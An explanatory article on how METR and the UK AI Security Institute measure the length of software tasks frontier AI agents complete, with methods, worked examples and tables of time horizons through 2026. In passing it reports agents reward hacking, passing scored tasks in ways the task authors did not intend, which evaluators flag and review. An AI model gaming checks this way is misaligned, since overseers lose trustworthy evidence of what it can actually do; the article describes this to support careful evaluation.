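# How long a software task AI models can complete, and what passing one hour means for human oversight

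## What task length means and where the one-hour figure comes from

In AI testing, task length is the time a skilled person would need to complete a task, and evaluators use it to measure difficulty. They give AI models a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and report how often the models succeed at tasks of different lengths, from a few minutes to a day. Claims that AI "can do hour-long tasks" come from tests of this kind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one such result in December 2025 in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public survey of test results. According to the report, the leading models of mid-2025 succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that would take an expert at least an hour, compared with less than 5% for the leading models of late 2023.

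These tests cover frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. A language model by itself only produces text. To do software work, it needs a program that runs the commands it writes and returns the results, so that it can write the next command. Evaluators call this program a scaffold. A model that runs in this loop with tools is an agent, and it can take many steps on a task without a person intervening.

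As an invented example of a one-hour task, suppose a small company has a program that turns its orders into a spreadsheet for the accountant, and orders that customers abroad place late in the evening appear under the wrong date. The task is to correct the error, leave the rest of the spreadsheet alone and add an automatic test that fails if the error returns. A competent programmer who has never seen the code reads it, reproduces the error with a sample order and finds the line where the program drops the time zone. She changes the line, discovers that a monthly summary relied on the old behaviour, repairs the summary and runs all the tests. This takes her an hour, which becomes the human baseline, so the task counts as one hour long for every model that later attempts it.

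The agent then gets the same code and instruction. When it stops, a scoring program feeds in a set of orders and compares the dates in the spreadsheet with the correct ones. Evaluators call such a task well specified because it has a clear goal and a program can check the result.

### Human time, wall-clock time and checking time

The spreadsheet task involves three durations: the hour the programmer needed, the time the agent runs, and the time someone needs to check the agent's correction. A "one-hour" result refers only to the programmer's hour.

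Even that hour depends on who does the task. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that introduced a widely used measure of task length in 2025, hires professionals to attempt its tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and have not seen the work before. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. The spreadsheet task would still count as an hour long even if the person who wrote the program could correct the date in ten minutes.

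Combining many small tasks does not make one long task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical multi-hour task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR chose this kind of work because, as its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, agents often seem able to do each single step but unable to string many steps together.

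An agent's running time, or wall-clock time, can be much shorter than the human baseline. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up. METR publishes no exact running times, since these vary with the company that hosts the model and the set-up of the agent. One agent might correct the spreadsheet in ten minutes and another might work on the same fault all night without fixing it, but the task length would be the same for both. METR therefore states on its page of explanations that a time horizon, its measure of task length, is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously.

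Of the three, checking time is the hardest to find in print. A program scores the results in METR's tests, so METR doesn't measure how long a person would need to judge them. Outside a test, someone at the company has to read the changed code, try it out and decide whether to rely on it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) compares buying software with building it, and lists the cost of verification separately from the cost of implementation. It gives no figures for either, and leaves open whether more capable agents lower the cost of verification along with that of implementation. It does cite a physicist who supervised a coding agent and found an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a similar problem at OpenAI, the developer of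 ChatGPT, where assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

Evaluators still have to check runs that are scored automatically. One evaluation at METR involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task. These could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Some of that time is spent dealing with broken infrastructure and faulty tasks, and some is spent on human review of runs that may contain reward hacking, where the agent gets a passing score in a way the task's author did not intend.

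### AISI's result of December 2025

AISI began testing frontier systems in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 by the time it published. The one-hour result comes from its "autonomy" tests, which measure how far a model can carry out simplified versions of AI research and of copying itself to other computers. These tests include well-scoped software engineering tasks, which AISI sorted by length. On tasks of at least an hour, the success rate rose from under 5% for the most advanced models of late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. AISI doesn't name the models, and its curves track the best performer up to each date, so the success rates describe the best model at the time rather than the typical model on sale.

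AISI grouped the tasks by experts' estimates of how long each would take a human expert. An overestimate can put a forty-minute task in the hour-long group, making the models look more capable than they are, and an underestimate can keep a hard task out of that group. The estimates are reasonable for sorting tasks into broad groups, but they are weak evidence that a model passed exactly sixty minutes.

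Each model normally attempted each task 10 times. AISI calculated a success rate for each task, such as 0.3 for three successes in ten attempts, and then averaged these rates across tasks. It cautions against reading much into small differences between models, but a rise from under 5% to over 40% is large.

A success rate of "over 40%" on hour-long software tasks means that the best model of mid-2025 failed more often than it succeeded. The average doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time. A model that always solves four tasks out of ten and never solves the other six averages 40%, and a user can learn which tasks to give it. A model that solves every task in four attempts out of ten also averages 40%, but the user can't predict which attempts will succeed. METR has published a breakdown of this kind for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On tasks of between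 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed in every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Shorter versions of the finding omit some of this detail. The body of the report refers to tasks that would take a person "at least an hour", with no upper limit, while its list of milestones refers to "hour-long" tasks. A sentence in the executive summary states that the most advanced systems complete software tasks of over an hour, but it gives no success rate. A reader who sees only that sentence could easily assume that the systems usually complete such tasks.

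The same report contains a second one-hour figure, for cyber tasks such as finding weaknesses in code. For software, AISI reported how often models succeeded at tasks of a given length. For cyber tasks, it used a method developed by METR to estimate the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time. That length grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Nobody can convert one figure into the other without the lengths of the individual tasks, so the figures don't show that models had passed one hour in cyber work but not in software. The software group has no stated upper limit, and if its tasks ran from one to ten hours, models could average 40% overall and still succeed more than half the time on tasks of exactly one hour.

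AISI also gives reasons why its figures might be too high or too low as a guide to ordinary use. They might be too high because success in a controlled test may not carry over to settings where cost, delay and compatibility with other systems matter. But AISI also often could not train the models further for the tasks, gave them less computing power than they could have used, and did not always build a scaffold to suit them, so the figures might be too low. On SWE-bench, a public collection of software problems, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, compared with a basic scaffold. Some of the progress credited to models may therefore come from the programs around them.

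AISI does not derive an oversight rule from the one-hour result. Its report does not set an interval at which a person should inspect an agent's work, or treat an hour as the limit of what an agent may do unattended. The UK government's press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that the report "is not intended to make policy recommendations" and does not assess present real-world risks. The release includes the one-hour result among its headline findings, but AISI's blog post *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* omits it and covers biology and chemistry, cyber security, safeguards, loss of control and emotional reliance on AI.

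AISI announced that regular editions would follow. The first edition covers models released up to October 2025, and its 40% figure describes models from that period. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

### One hour as a reporting category

AISI needed boundaries between shorter and longer tasks and put one at one hour, a round number. Nobody has shown that models gain or lose a particular ability when a task grows from 55 minutes to 65. Other organisations use different boundaries. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, has bands of two to four hours and four to eight hours for the company's own research work, with estimated success rates in October 2026 of 46% and 35%.

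METR's charts cannot show whether difficulty jumps at one hour, because METR's method assumes a smooth curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) relaxed part of that assumption and fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Outside that range, it rose steadily with each doubling of task length. Fithian's curve is also smooth, so it might miss a very narrow jump, but the only irregularity it shows ends well before one hour.

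### Where readers of these figures disagree

Some critics question whether human working time is a good enough measure of difficulty to support an exact figure. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people on contrived tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026), reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The pace of improvement barely changed, but the lengths themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as people differ from one another. A nominal hour could then be anything from about 26 minutes to about 2 hours 20 minutes.

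People also disagree about how often a model must succeed to count as able to do a task. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls 50% a low bar and considers reliability the real weakness of these systems. METR replies that measuring at 99% would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that it expects a similar trend at higher success rates. That trend describes how fast models improve, so it doesn't make a model that fails half the time more reliable.

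People also disagree about how much tests made up of tidy tasks can show about real work, which is often messier. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that in real workplaces the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the job was done well. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents did worse on messier ones.

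People who accept all the numbers can still disagree about whether supervisors should respond to longer tasks with more frequent checks, different kinds of checks, or a limit, in hours, on what an agent may do alone.

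## How a time horizon is calculated

To calculate a time horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the people's times. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and later added newer models. METR has since changed the tasks twice and corrected a mistake in the fitting, so a model's horizon depends partly on which version of the method was used.

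### The tasks

METR's first task set, TH1, has 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names (3 seconds) |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from sample files (56 minutes) |
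| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Make a script that trains a language model run as fast as possible without changing what it does |

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. Each task consists of written instructions, starting files and a scoring program. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't train models on them, deliberately or by accident. A ten-minute task may be the easiest useful step in a software project, such as configuring a common package. According to Kwa and colleagues, the shortest tasks that could be economically useful on their own take about an hour.

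RE-Bench tasks are machine learning research problems with no set endpoint, so people work for eight hours and try to get the best score they can.

METR wrote SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) to measure early models. The shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, failed all of them. Each SWAA task is a single step in a programmer's work, such as choosing which file to open, deciding which team should handle an alert or completing one word of code. METR wrote 71 of these tasks before running any model on them, then dropped those that more than one person got wrong. Most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take over 4 minutes. Few tasks fall between 15 seconds and 4 minutes, so METR can say little about horizons in that range.

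### How METR times people

METR calls the people who set the times "baseliners." For HCAST, it hired experienced professionals, who worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and discarded attempts in which someone used a forbidden AI tool. It paid for up to eight hours on a task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

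These people lacked context, by which Kwa and colleagues mean information that an experienced employee uses but that the task description leaves out and an outside expert wouldn't have. A program's maintainer remembers its earlier faults, knows where to look in the code, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. To see how much context matters, the team timed maintainers and contractors on real problems from one of METR's code repositories. A maintainer fixed one file-not-found error in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81 minutes to produce an equally good fix. Contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long on the problems that both groups attempted. METR designed the HCAST tasks to need little context, so the gap should be smaller there.

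Part of the recorded time has little to do with a task's difficulty. The team watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On tasks of all lengths, they spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had once known, such as how to set up a particular network connection.

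METR timed the other two collections differently. Every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours long because that was the time limit. Baseliners could use AI tools on these tasks. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web program that started the clock after they had read the general instructions and stopped it when they answered. The usual set-up would have added seconds or tens of seconds to each measurement, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds.

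METR used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. It had no usable human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated them from the times of similar tasks and from informal test runs.

### Why only successful attempts count

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. For three people, this is the cube root of their times multiplied together. If they finish in 20, 40 and 270 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. The slowest person has much more influence on the ordinary average, and human times on these tasks tend to include a few very long ones. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better.

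Of 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded. METR leaves out the failures partly because, to use them properly, it would have to estimate how the chance of success rises with time for each task, which would take many more attempts. The team also thought many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as missing expertise, boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme added to the problem, since a contractor who was stuck could often earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to another task.

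Counting only successful attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If most people would need ten hours for a task and METR pays for eight, only the fastest people will finish, and only their times will count. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues are less confident in those tasks' lengths and suspect they are too short, which would make the models' horizons too short as well. When ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts in a reanalysis of METR's data, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

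Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for models. The result was about an hour and a half, much less than the eight hours or so one might expect from the time they could be paid for. The team considers this figure artificially low because of the way people gave up. A model with a two-hour horizon has therefore not necessarily overtaken the professionals who set the times.

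### How METR runs and scores the agents

For the original paper, METR ran each model about eight times on each task. In the basic scaffold, the model runs one command at a time until it submits an answer or reaches its text limit. OpenAI's o1 had trouble using tools in this scaffold, so METR gave it one that generates six possible commands at each step, has the model rate them, and runs the highest-rated one.

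METR developed the scaffolds on separate practice tasks and didn't adapt them to individual test tasks, apart from a simpler prompt for SWAA. The allowance was large enough that most models stopped improving long before they reached it. METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time each on o1 and the first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made only minor changes for the other models. Kwa and colleagues call their results a reasonable lower bound because a better scaffold might have improved some models' performance.

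A program then scores each run from 0 to 1. Many tasks allow only a 0 or a 1, and for the others METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. On HCAST, the pass mark is the score the baseliners had to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. A run just below the pass mark counts as a failure, the same as a run that achieved nothing.

When Kwa and colleagues counted partial scores instead of using a pass mark, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They kept the pass mark because averaging half the available score is easier than matching a person half the time.

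Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs for suspected reward hacking. Reviewers then check the flagged runs and correct the scores where necessary before METR uses them.

### Fitting the curve

At this point, METR has a length for each task and a record of the model's successes and failures. It fits the following formula to them:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the task length and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope, β, describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Logarithms to base 2 count doublings, so log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times t must double to reach h. If the task is as long as the horizon, this number is zero and p = σ(0) = 0.5.

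The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Each halving of the task length multiplies the odds by e^β.

METR adapted this formula from item response theory, a set of methods for analysing exams. Examiners use these methods to estimate each question's difficulty from candidates' answers. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on the human time, so it can calculate each model's horizon independently of other models. This works only if human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for models. In the original data, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success. The fit also assumes that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty, but Fithian found almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes.

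### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each of seven invented tasks, including the spreadsheet correction described earlier. The last column shows the success rates from the fitted curve.

| Invented task | Human time | Successes in 8 attempts | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a label throughout a small program | 8 minutes | 8 | 100% | 85% |
| Add a missing check to a web form | 15 minutes | 6 | 75% | 77% |
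| Find out why a test fails only on Mondays | 30 minutes | 3 | 38% | 65% |
| Correct the dates in the order spreadsheet | 1 hour | 5 | 63% | 50% |
| Move old customer records to a new database | 2 hours | 3 | 38% | 35% |
| Make a slow search four times faster | 4 hours | 1 | 13% | 23% |
| Build a small booking system | 8 hours | 2 | 25% | 14% |

The curve can be fitted by eye on a plot of success rate against task length, with every doubling of length given the same width. Success generally falls as tasks get longer, but the agent did worse on the half-hour task than on the hour-long one, and better on the eight-hour task than on the four-hour one. A steadily falling curve can't pass through all the points, so it is drawn through the middle of them. It crosses 50% at about one hour, which gives h = 60 minutes.

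The slope, β, comes from a second point on the same curve. At 15 minutes, two doublings below the horizon, the curve is at about 77%. The odds there are 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3.3 is about 1.2. Dividing by the two doublings gives β = 0.6. A computer estimates h and β by finding the values that make the recorded successes and failures most probable, which for this table are also about 60 minutes and 0.6.

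The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, without any further tests. The odds at 80% are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386, so:

0.6 × (log₂ 60 − log₂ t) = 1.386

log₂ 60 − log₂ t = 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31

t = 60 / 2^2.31 = 60 / 4.96 ≈ 12 minutes

This agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. The ratio depends only on the slope, β. With β = 1, success would fall more steeply around the one-hour mark, and the 80% horizon would be about 23 minutes. For the models in the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69 in this formula.

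The example leaves out how METR weights similar tasks. Some tasks are variants of each other, such as making a crossword on a 3×3 grid and making one on a 5×5 grid. A model that can do one can probably do the other, so weighting all tasks equally would give too much credit for a single skill. METR therefore groups such tasks into families and gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of nine crossword tasks then counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

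### How the error bars work

A different set of tasks would have given a somewhat different horizon. METR estimates how different with a bootstrap, which creates new data sets by drawing at random from the existing one. The bootstrap first draws task families, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task. At each step, some items can appear more than once and others not at all. METR repeats this 10,000 times and fits a curve to each sample. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

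Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are for models. If a task set happens to contain many easy ones, every model's horizon will be too long, but comparisons between models will be less affected. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. The bootstrap treats the human times as exactly known. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for uncertainty in those times widens its intervals by 14%.

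The intervals become much wider when a model can do almost everything in the task set. Lee explains that METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take four hours and a model succeeds at 75% of them. The curve then reaches 50% only beyond the range of the data, so the estimate depends heavily on its slope. A curve through that four-hour point reaches 50% at about 14 hours if its slope is 0.6, and at about 27 hours if its slope is 0.4.

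METR has had this problem with real models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the set contains few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses.

### From horizons to a doubling time

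To measure how fast the best horizon grows, METR plots each leading model's horizon against the date the model was announced by its developer, again on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space. It then fits a straight line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The doubling time is the number of days the line takes to rise by one doubling.

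Suppose four models appear six months apart, each better than all earlier ones, with horizons of 15, 37, 74 and 120 minutes. The gains between successive models are about 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7 doublings, and the fitted line gives a doubling time of six months. A model with a 50-minute horizon, released by another developer alongside the last of these, would not affect the line because a better model already existed.

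For the leading models of 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days (interval 166 to 240), and nearly the same figure, 204 days, for the 80% horizon. An error that affects all tasks equally would not change the doubling time. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the horizons would still grow at the same rate. However, an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, because newer models' horizons depend on the longer tasks.

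### TH1.1 and the correction of March 2026

METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The new tasks all came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. METR also revised 53 existing tasks, changing the definition, the human time or both. Most of the tasks it revised or removed had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to reward-hack.

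The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the other 26. TH1 had 6 long tasks with measured times, so all of the growth was in tasks with estimated lengths.

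METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had written, to Inspect, an open-source system from AISI. To see whether this affected the results, it ran five models on the TH1 tasks in both systems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better in Vivaria, and o3's horizon was 94 minutes there compared with 78 in Inspect. METR found no significant difference for the other three models. It attributes most of the change between TH1 and TH1.1 to the new tasks and to chance.

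The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. As a result, the doubling time for the trend since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR believes the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty because they were added without strict selection rules. It considers TH1.1 the better set but accepts that the new set measures a slightly different quantity.

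On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The mistake involved regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values for the numbers in a formula and can make the fitted curve flatter than the data alone would. This matters most for models that solve nearly all the tasks, because a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, as in the example with the four-hour tasks. The mistake affected METR's measurements, so horizons from before and after that date are not directly comparable, even when both are labeled TH1.1.

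### TH2

TH1.1 was soon too easy for the best models, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as nearly saturated and in need of still longer tasks. Such tasks are expensive to make because someone has to work on each for days to establish how long it takes a human. Kwa and colleagues also warned in 2025 that success on difficult, realistic tasks is often too complex for a program to judge.

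METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are estimated to take people much longer than the original ones, and more of them are open-ended. The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment. In one, a model designs a new test for AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. In another, the model scores philosophical arguments, and METR compares its performance with people's.

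When researchers do the scoring, as they do for the test designs, the result depends partly on their opinion of good work, and METR has to spend staff time on every attempt. The curve may also not fit longer tasks. In October 2026, Fithian recommended publishing each time horizon with diagnostic plots that show whether success rates follow the assumed relation with human time, especially when a task set grows to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include one appendix on time horizon diagnostics and another on how METR estimates difficulty and measures how long people take.

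## The measurements from 2023 to late 2026

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% time horizon of about four minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It gave no firm figure because TH1.1 has very few tasks longer than that. The table below covers models that set or came close to the record between those dates.

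Only rows with the same entry in the "Task set" column are comparable. "Old fit" marks TH1.1 estimates from before METR corrected its curve fitting on 3 March 2026, and "corrected" marks later estimates.

| Model | Released | Task set | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | TH1 | 5 min | 3 to 10 min | 1 min |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | TH1.1, old fit | 4 min | 2 to 7 min | 37 s |
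| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | TH1 | 56 min | 28 min to 1 h 34 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | TH1.1, old fit | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | TH1 | 1 h 34 min | 48 min to 2 h 45 min | 20 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | TH1.1, old fit | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1 | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 25 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.1, old fit | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | – |
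| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | TH1 | 2 h 53 min | 1 h 21 min to 6 h 51 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1.1, old fit | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1, old fit | 14 h 30 min | – | 1 h 3 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1, corrected | about 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h | – |
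| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | TH1.1, corrected | at least 16 h | – | 3 to 4 h |

Most of the 50% horizons come from METR's January 2026 announcement of TH1.1, which listed no 80% horizons. The 80% horizons for o3 and GPT-5 come from METR's report on GPT-5, as cited in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

Mixing the task sets gives misleading growth rates. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew about 26-fold in TH1 and about 61-fold in TH1.1. Combining GPT-4's figure from TH1 with GPT-5's from TH1.1 gives 40-fold, which matches neither task set. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured with TH1. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed large changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the leaders at release to affect the trend.

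### When models passed one hour

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was the first model to reach a one-hour horizon at a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues first estimated its horizon at about 50 minutes. The estimate was 56 minutes in METR's later TH1 data and exactly 60 in TH1.1. The TH1.1 interval starts at 32 minutes, so the true horizon could easily have been below an hour.

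A stricter test requires the whole interval to be above one hour. In TH1.1, the first model in the table to meet it is o3, from April 2025, with a lower limit of 74 minutes. In TH1, o3's lower limit was 48 minutes, and the first model to meet the test was GPT-5 in August. Models passed one hour in February, April or August 2025, depending on the task set and how strict the test is. AISI estimated that models passed one hour on cyber tasks by mid-2025, which falls in the same period.

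The 80% horizon took about a year longer to pass one hour. At the end of 2025, the best 80% horizon in METR's data was about half an hour. By METR's figures at the time, Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to pass one hour, at 1 hour 3 minutes in February 2026. The three-minute margin is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, and METR corrected its curve fitting a few weeks later, so "early 2026" is a safer date than any particular month. By April 2026, the best 80% horizon was about an hour and a half.

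Naam reports METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview as 4 hours, while others report it as about 3. The difference is less than half a doubling, or under two months of progress at the recent pace. Both figures are well above an hour.

These dates apply to METR's tasks. On OpenAI's own research tasks of two to four hours, the estimated success rate was still below 50% in October 2026.

The dates also depend on which models METR chose to test. METR tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, because it sometimes skips a release and can take a long time to publish. It added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, about a month after the release. An untested model could have passed the one-hour mark before the model credited with passing it first.

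### A year in which the two horizons separated

During 2025, the 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% horizon. In TH1, the 50% horizon roughly tripled, from 94 minutes for o3 in April to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Over the same period, the best 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes to 32 minutes, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was thus almost 11 times as long as its 80% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found a ratio of four to six for earlier models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, a news item about the result, concludes that the model's advantage lies mainly in longer tasks. The same conclusion follows from how METR fits its curve. The formula has a single slope for tasks of every length, so unusually good results on long tasks flatten the whole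 curve. This raises the 50% horizon and leaves the 80% horizon unchanged, or even lowers it.

In a 2025 reply to tdo's post about GPT-5, a reader doubted that any model that year would have eight times GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and none did. But a few months into 2026, Mythos Preview was reported to have a horizon of 3 to 4 hours, about seven to ten times GPT-5's. The multiple is only approximate because the two figures come from different task sets.

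### How fast the horizon has doubled

METR's doubling times differ mainly because they cover different periods. The doubling times in the table below are for the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Period | TH1 | TH1.1, old fit |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

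The "about seven months" that many articles quote is the figure for the whole period since 2019. METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the TH1.1 tasks, so the TH1.1 figure in the first row uses their TH1 horizons. The periods that start earlier include the later ones. A line fitted to all the data averages several years of slower growth with the faster growth since 2024. METR notes that a straight line fits the TH1.1 points slightly less closely than the TH1 points.

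METR's original paper reported that the length of task AI models can complete doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America reports that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but that is closer to what METR found for the period since 2023.

The choice of period makes a large difference over a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. By February 2026, the horizon would have grown to 3.6 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, about 7 hours with 131 days, and about 17 hours with 89 days. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared that month, and its corrected estimate is about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is hard to reconcile with the slowest rate, but the interval is too wide to choose between the other two.

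The 89-day figure has the weakest support of the three. METR gives no interval for it, and only some of the 11 record-setting models in the full TH1.1 trend since 2019 date from 2024 or later. The 131-day figure has stronger support. Its interval overlaps with TH1's, although METR notes that these intervals describe how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, while TH1 and TH1.1 share most of their tasks.

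In a separate calculation, AISI used METR's 80% horizons instead. The calculation starts with o1-preview, released in September 2024, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AISI found a doubling time of 4.2 months without Claude Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. These are close to METR's figure of 131 days, or 4.3 months, even though METR used a different success rate and period.

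All of these figures assume exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Using models released up to March 2025, METR compared the exponential with a straight line, in which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbola, in which growth speeds up until the horizon becomes infinite at a particular date. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR also considered a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. It saw no sign of levelling off in the data, and without one, small changes in the measurements change the predicted ceiling enormously. These data therefore cannot show whether there is a ceiling or how high it would be.

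### AISI's cyber series

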